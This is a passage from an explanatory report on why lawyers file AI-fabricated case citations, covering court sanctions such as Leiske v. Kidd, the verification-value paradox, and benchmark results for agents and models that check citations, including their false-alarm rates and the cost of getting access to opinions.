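All three accounts of invented citations rely on checking. Critics of the models tell lawyers to verify every sentence. Better training would still leave some errors for a reader to find, and courts already require whoever signs a filing to have checked it.

Court records make checking look less effective than it is because they leave out the invented cases that lawyers catch and delete before filing. The records are still useful for learning how checks fail.

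### The reasons lawyers give

Restrepo and colleagues recount that in the early cases, lawyers mostly said they had not known what a chatbot could do. Few lawyers can still say that convincingly. Liu and colleagues point to three cases from 2025 and 2026 in which lawyers blamed a lack of time instead.

Others thought that somebody else had checked the citations, or should have. An order from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) describes how the judge's staff caught false citations in a brief. The senior lawyer, in New York, had asked a local colleague to sign and file it. She fired the new lawyer who had used AI, but did not explain why she had not read the cases herself. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a similar case in Delaware. A magistrate judge issued $3,000 sanctions against two lawyers but spared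 the local one, who said the filing had reached him at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.

Adding reviewers can make checking worse if each relies on the others. Suppose three people would each catch 70% of false citations when working alone. If their checks are independent, all three will miss a given error less than 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If each skims because two colleagues are also looking, and catches only 20%, together they will miss about half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

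Some lawyers admit their errors without giving an excuse. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware declined to sanction a lawyer who had filed AI-drafted arguments without proper review, because he disclosed the errors quickly and took full responsibility. Other lawyers give explanations that turn out to be untrue. Brinsa reports that the Justice Department lawyer who claimed to have filed a draft by mistake had not disclosed that the errors came from an AI platform. The department's investigators found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour.

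Overreliance on fluent prose probably plays a part in missed errors, though lawyers seldom tell a judge that they found the text convincing. The programming experiment that Mik cites suggests that good presentation can lead people to prefer a wrong answer. Legal training does not remove the risk, since Judge Wilner found the invented authorities in *Lacey* persuasive until he looked them up. The trial with law students is more reassuring because using Vincent AI did not add hallucinations to their work. To measure the effect of fluency directly, researchers could plant the same errors in a polished brief and a clumsy one and compare how many lawyers find in each.

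### The correction in *Leiske v. Kidd*

The Delaware case in which a lawyer answered a challenge by deleting quotation marks shows that lawyers can miss errors for reasons other than ignorance or lack of training. Richard Rollo, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool not yet approved for general use at the firm. According to Brinsa, he used it to help draft and condense the brief, and assigned the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. He filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output.

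According to the July order that required Rollo and the firm to explain themselves (Will, 2026, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*), the plaintiffs filed the brief on 22 January, and the defendants pointed out the false material five days later. Rollo's side filed a corrected version the next day, but it still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for the idea that fiduciaries, who have a duty to act in a company's interest, almost always have a financial stake aligned with the company's. That idea does not appear in *Perconti*, which concerns the use of company money for someone's personal benefit.

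The edit made the error harder to find, because without the quotation marks, searching the decision for the words no longer helps. Somebody has to read *Perconti* to discover that it does not support the sentence. Rollo also complained that the defendants should have raised the problem with him before telling the court, and insisted that the authorities supported his arguments. Will answered that there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer submits false citations. She ordered Rollo to explain why the flawed propositions had stayed in and to say whether he had personally read the opinions before filing the correction.

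She also held that a lawyer cannot meet the duty to check by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". This rule raises the question of how much time an AI tool saves a lawyer who follows it.

### The verification-value paradox

Joshua Yuvaraj of the University of Auckland argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that gains in efficiency from AI "will be met by a correspondingly greater imperative to manually verify" its output. He hypothesizes that the time lawyers spend checking will often nearly cancel out the time they save in drafting, leaving the tool with little net value. In the university's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he adds that lawyers who skip the checking may face negligence claims. He compares them to the consulting firm Deloitte, which partly refunded the Australian government for a report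 with alleged AI errors.

A hypothetical brief needs 20 citations. A lawyer working by hand reads 30 cases to find them, spending 12 minutes on each. An AI tool supplies a draft with 20 citations to real cases, but four of the cases do not support the points they are cited for, and replacing each takes half an hour.

| Task | By hand | AI draft, citations only looked up | AI draft, every case read |
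|---|---|---|---|
| Reading cases | 6 h | 0 | 4 h |
| Writing, or prompting and editing | 4 h | 2 h | 2 h |
| Looking up 20 citations | 0 | 40 min | 40 min |
| Replacing four bad citations | 0 | 0 | 2 h |
| Total | 10 h | 2 h 40 min | 8 h 40 min |

The lawyer who only looks up the citations appears to save more than seven hours but files four misrepresentations, while the one who reads every case saves 80 minutes. If seven citations failed, which is roughly the failure rate for legal claims in Fan and colleagues' early-2026 test, using the AI draft would take ten minutes longer than working by hand.

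The example also shows that the strong form of the paradox is wrong, because greater efficiency need not bring more checking. If better models reduced the bad citations from four to one, the total time would fall to 7 hours 10 minutes. Even with a tool that made no errors, the work would take 6 hours 40 minutes, because the lawyer would still have to read the 20 cases. In this example, a lawyer who does what courts require can therefore save at most a third of the time.

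Much legal work involves no citations, and checking it can take far less time than drafting it. A lawyer who already knows the documents in a case, for example, can correct a chronology much faster than write one. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) makes a similar distinction, with light checking for low-stakes tasks and heavy checking for core legal work. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner's critique, objects that Yuvaraj has no robust new evidence. It also argues that firms adopt AI for parts of a file, so AI's weakness at legal research does not make it useless for the other parts.

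The best evidence against Yuvaraj's claim of negligible value is the law-student trial, in which AI substantially raised productivity on most tasks. The two are hard to reconcile, though the trial provides little evidence about briefs full of case law. Whether AI helps with research also depends on the lawyer. Someone new to a field may read three cases for each one worth citing, so a list in which most suggestions are worth citing saves a lot of reading. A specialist who already knows the leading cases gains much less, but the newcomer is more likely to miss a subtle misreading.

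### What software can look up

Software could reduce the checking that people have to do if it checked citations reliably. A program can confirm that a citation exists with a simple lookup and check a quotation with a text search. Checking whether a case supports a claim is harder, because the program has to obtain the opinion, find the relevant passage, and distinguish the court's own ruling from a party's argument or a dissent.

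Neither AI-detection software nor asking a model the same question twice can replace looking up the law. Brinsa points out that software that estimates whether AI wrote a filing can raise a question about authorship but can't establish what the law is. Repeating a question fails because a model can give the same wrong answer each time. Liu and colleagues tested this by accident when they reused 300 model-written statements of what a case had decided from an earlier study by Dahl and colleagues, in which 115 had counted as sound because the model's answers were consistent. Liu and colleagues checked all 300 against Westlaw and could confirm only 42, so at least 73 of the 115 were consistent errors.

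### A test of citation checkers

Those 300 statements became part of a benchmark of 1,300 excerpts. The other 1,000 come from briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots could have contaminated them. Liu and colleagues planted errors in half of these 1,000 excerpts, using five types they had seen in real filings. The benchmark contains 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them false.

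They then gave the excerpts to agents, language models that work in steps and use tools. At each step the agent could look up a citation on CourtListener, search the web, open an opinion or search its text. It also kept a written record of the citations it had confirmed. The next table gives the share of each error type that two agents found. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, and the other was Anthropic's Claude Code, running on Opus 4.8.

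| Error | How the researchers made it | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | Changed the reference to one that leads nowhere | 100% | 94% |
| Wrong case name | Swapped the name or reference with another real case's | 100% | 84% |
| Wrong page | Moved the pincite to an earlier page of the same case | 53% | 4% |
| False quotation | Replaced a word or two with synonyms | 95% | 72% |
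| Misrepresented authority | Altered the holding, or used a model's false statement of it | 83% | 66% |

GPT-5 found every fabricated citation, as expected for a task that only requires looking citations up. This part of the test was somewhat easy because many of the planted references named series of law reports that do not exist, whereas a chatbot usually invents a page in a real series. But GPT-5 also caught every citation with a mismatched case name, which is the error a reader finds when looking up an invented page in a real series. Both agents failed on page numbers, largely because free copies of opinions often lack them. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

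Overall, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the planted errors. This measure is called recall, the share of real errors that the checker flags. Without tools, GPT-5's recall was only 58.2%. A checker could reach 100% recall by flagging everything, so researchers also measure precision, the share of its flags that are right. The F1 score combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

GPT-5's F1 score was 55.0%, and rearranging the formula gives its precision:

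P = F1 × R / (2R − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.550) = 0.41

About six in ten of its alarms were therefore false. Claude Code raised far fewer false alarms, with a precision of 76.1%, but its recall was only 62.8%. Its F1 score of 68.8% was the best in the test. Both companies have since released stronger models, which would probably do better.

### When false citations are rare

About one citation in four in the benchmark is false. A careful lawyer's draft should contain far fewer, which makes each alarm less likely to be correct. Among 1,000 citations in the benchmark's proportions, 246 would be false, and GPT-5 would catch 208 of them. Its 41% precision implies that it would also raise about 301 false alarms, or 40 for every 100 sound citations. The table below keeps the detection and false-alarm rates fixed and lowers the number of false citations. It treats each alarm as concerning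 one citation, a slight simplification because the agents could also flag a quotation or a holding separately.

| False citations in 1,000 | GPT-5: caught | GPT-5: false alarms | GPT-5: precision | Claude Code: caught | Claude Code: false alarms | Claude Code: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 246 (benchmark) | 208 | 301 | 41% | 155 | 49 | 76% |
| 50 | 42 | 380 | 10% | 31 | 61 | 34% |
| 10 | 8 | 396 | 2% | 6 | 64 | 9% |

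If ten of 1,000 citations were false, the GPT-5 agent would flag 404, and only about one in fifty of those would be false. Someone who followed up 50 alarms and found one error might well stop checking. Still, a lawyer who read only the flagged cases would find eight of the ten errors with 40% of the reading. Court clerks could use alarms to decide which cases to open first, but a court could not treat an alarm as evidence of misconduct.

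Many false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. The benchmark's test set included 132 genuine citations that could not be found there. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false, apparently treating a failed search as proof that the citation was invented. GPT-5 flagged 25%, and it confirmed 40 of the others in other ways, such as finding another opinion that cited the same case.

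GPT-5 also often repeated failed searches, and in nearly 30% of excerpts it reached its limit of 30 steps. It averaged about 15 steps on excerpts that typically contained two citations. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000 citations, so checking a whole filing would take much more work.

A few of the apparent false alarms were correct. They exposed 17 small errors that lawyers had made in the original briefs, years before chatbots could have caused them. Most were slips in a name or number, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*, or volume 587 for volume 567. Some were misquotations. One brief, for example, had "so theoretical and broad" where the source reads "so abstract and sweeping". None was an invented case, although Liu and colleagues mention a 2009 ruling from Puerto Rico that discusses one. Lawyers made citation errors before chatbots, then,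 but mostly ones that a reader can fix in a minute. The 17 errors also show that software can find mistakes that careful lawyers overlook.

### Checking against the full opinion

A checker that already has the decision does much better. *When Citations Mislead?* tested this with 3,396 short claims about 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court. Some claims were accurate, some contradicted the decision, and others added something the decision did not contain. Seven models received the full text of the decision and had to classify each claim. The best, a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time.

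Overall, the seven models accepted 4.3% of the contradicted claims as supported, and 15.4% of the claims that had no basis in the decision. Noticing that a text contradicts a claim is easier than establishing that nothing in the text supports it. The models did worst when a claim mentioned a plausible precedent that the decision never cites. They also had some trouble telling a majority's holding from a dissent.

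In some cases the models relied on what they had learned in training. One decision identified a traffic offence only by its section number, while the claim described it as leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. Most of the models accepted the claim because the section does cover that offence. Many lawyers would accept it too, so the strict labels slightly exaggerate the danger. But models that rely on their training in this way would also accept a citation for a correct rule that the cited case never mentions.

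For a rough comparison of the two benchmarks, suppose that 50 of 1,000 citations lack support. At their combined rates, the seven models would catch 42 of the 50, as many as the GPT-5 agent would. But they would raise about 21 false alarms instead of 380, because they wrongly rejected 2.2% of accurate claims. The tests differ in other ways, and a model wrote the accurate claims in the New York test, which may have made them easier to confirm than claims written by a lawyer. Even so, much of the agent's trouble seems to come from having to find the opinion, and less from misinterpreting it.

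### Requiring a second model to agree

Models make different mistakes. In the New York test, 290 claims produced errors in at least three of the seven models, but only eight produced errors in all seven. A second model could therefore catch many of the first one's errors, and in October 2026 Demir measured how many.

Demir used CaseHOLD, a set of 5,314 passages from American opinions. Each passage cites a case, with the description of that case's holding left blank, and the model chooses from five candidate holdings. Demir replaced the correct holding in 1,670 items with a similar one from another case and added a sixth option, "none". The six generative models often chose a holding instead of "none", probably because ordinary scoring rewards guesses.

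Four other models in the study were decision models, a type that appeared in September 2026. They are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong holding in 30% of the altered items, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the generative models. But Jev answered "none" in 26% of the items that contained the right holding, while Gemini did so in only 4%. A user can adjust this balance by setting how high the probability of "none" must be before the system abstains.

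Demir then accepted Gemini's answer only when a decision model called pplx-decider chose the same option. Disagreements went to a person. The table gives the results per 1,000 questions.

| | Gemini alone | Gemini, if pplx-decider agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong citations | 184 | 94 |
| Needless reviews by a person | 30 | 127 |

The rule removes 90 wrong citations and adds 97 needless reviews, so it is worth using if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as a needless review (97 divided by 90). In a court filing it surely is, since a review takes minutes and a wrong citation can cost thousands of dollars. If a wrong citation is ten times as bad as a review, the best policy for most pairs of models is to send more than half of the items to a person, which leaves wrong citations in about 2% of the items or fewer.

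The second model should probably be a different kind from the first. In one example from Demir, all six generative models chose the same wrong holding, so any two of them would have agreed. Three of the four decision models answered "none".

This task is narrower than checking a brief. The models saw only the passage that cites a case, not the case itself, and they picked from a list. Demir also removed the right holding from nearly a third of the items, which is probably more often than a good search would miss it. The result still supports using disagreement to decide what a lawyer reads first, but it doesn't justify skipping the rest, because 94 wrong citations in 1,000 would be far too many for a court.

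### Who can afford to check

The software costs far less than people's time. Demir paid about 66 cents per 1,000 questions for Gemini and about a cent for pplx-decider. A small model trained for 90 minutes on one workstation, using Jev's probabilities, nearly matched Jev, so a firm that cannot send client documents to an outside service could run its own. The 127 needless reviews would take people over 25 hours at 12 minutes each.

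Obtaining the opinions can also be expensive. American judicial opinions are in the public domain, but no free central service holds them all. The federal courts' system, PACER, charges by the page, and Liu and colleagues cite a county law library's finding that commercial services routinely charge up to $100 per query. At the top price, looking up 20 citations would cost $2,000. CourtListener is free but incomplete, and it does not show whether a decision is still good law.

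These costs weigh most on self-represented litigants, who are also among the people most likely to need an AI draft. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of how Reddit users verify legal advice from AI, cites British guidance for judges acknowledging that such litigants routinely use these tools. Liu and colleagues warn that if American courts keep raising penalties without making cases easier to look up, these litigants may give up AI altogether. If responsible use requires a paid database, hiring a lawyer could be cheaper. Liu and colleagues would prefer free access to all case law and checking tools that anyone can use.

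When the filer does not check a citation, the other side has to, and then the court. A false citation takes longer to check than a genuine one, because a real case usually turns up in the first search, while a failed search has to be repeated elsewhere before concluding that the case is invented. Judges' clerks may spend more of their time on this. A federal court in Virginia has observed that AI lets self-represented litigants write longer pleadings and makes those pleadings more likely to contain invented law.

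Sanctions do not always compensate the people who find the errors. In *Leiske*, the defendants' lawyers found the false material in the original brief. They then wrote again to list what remained after the correction and to report similar problems in another of the plaintiffs' briefs, but Rollo's $2,500 sanction went to the court.
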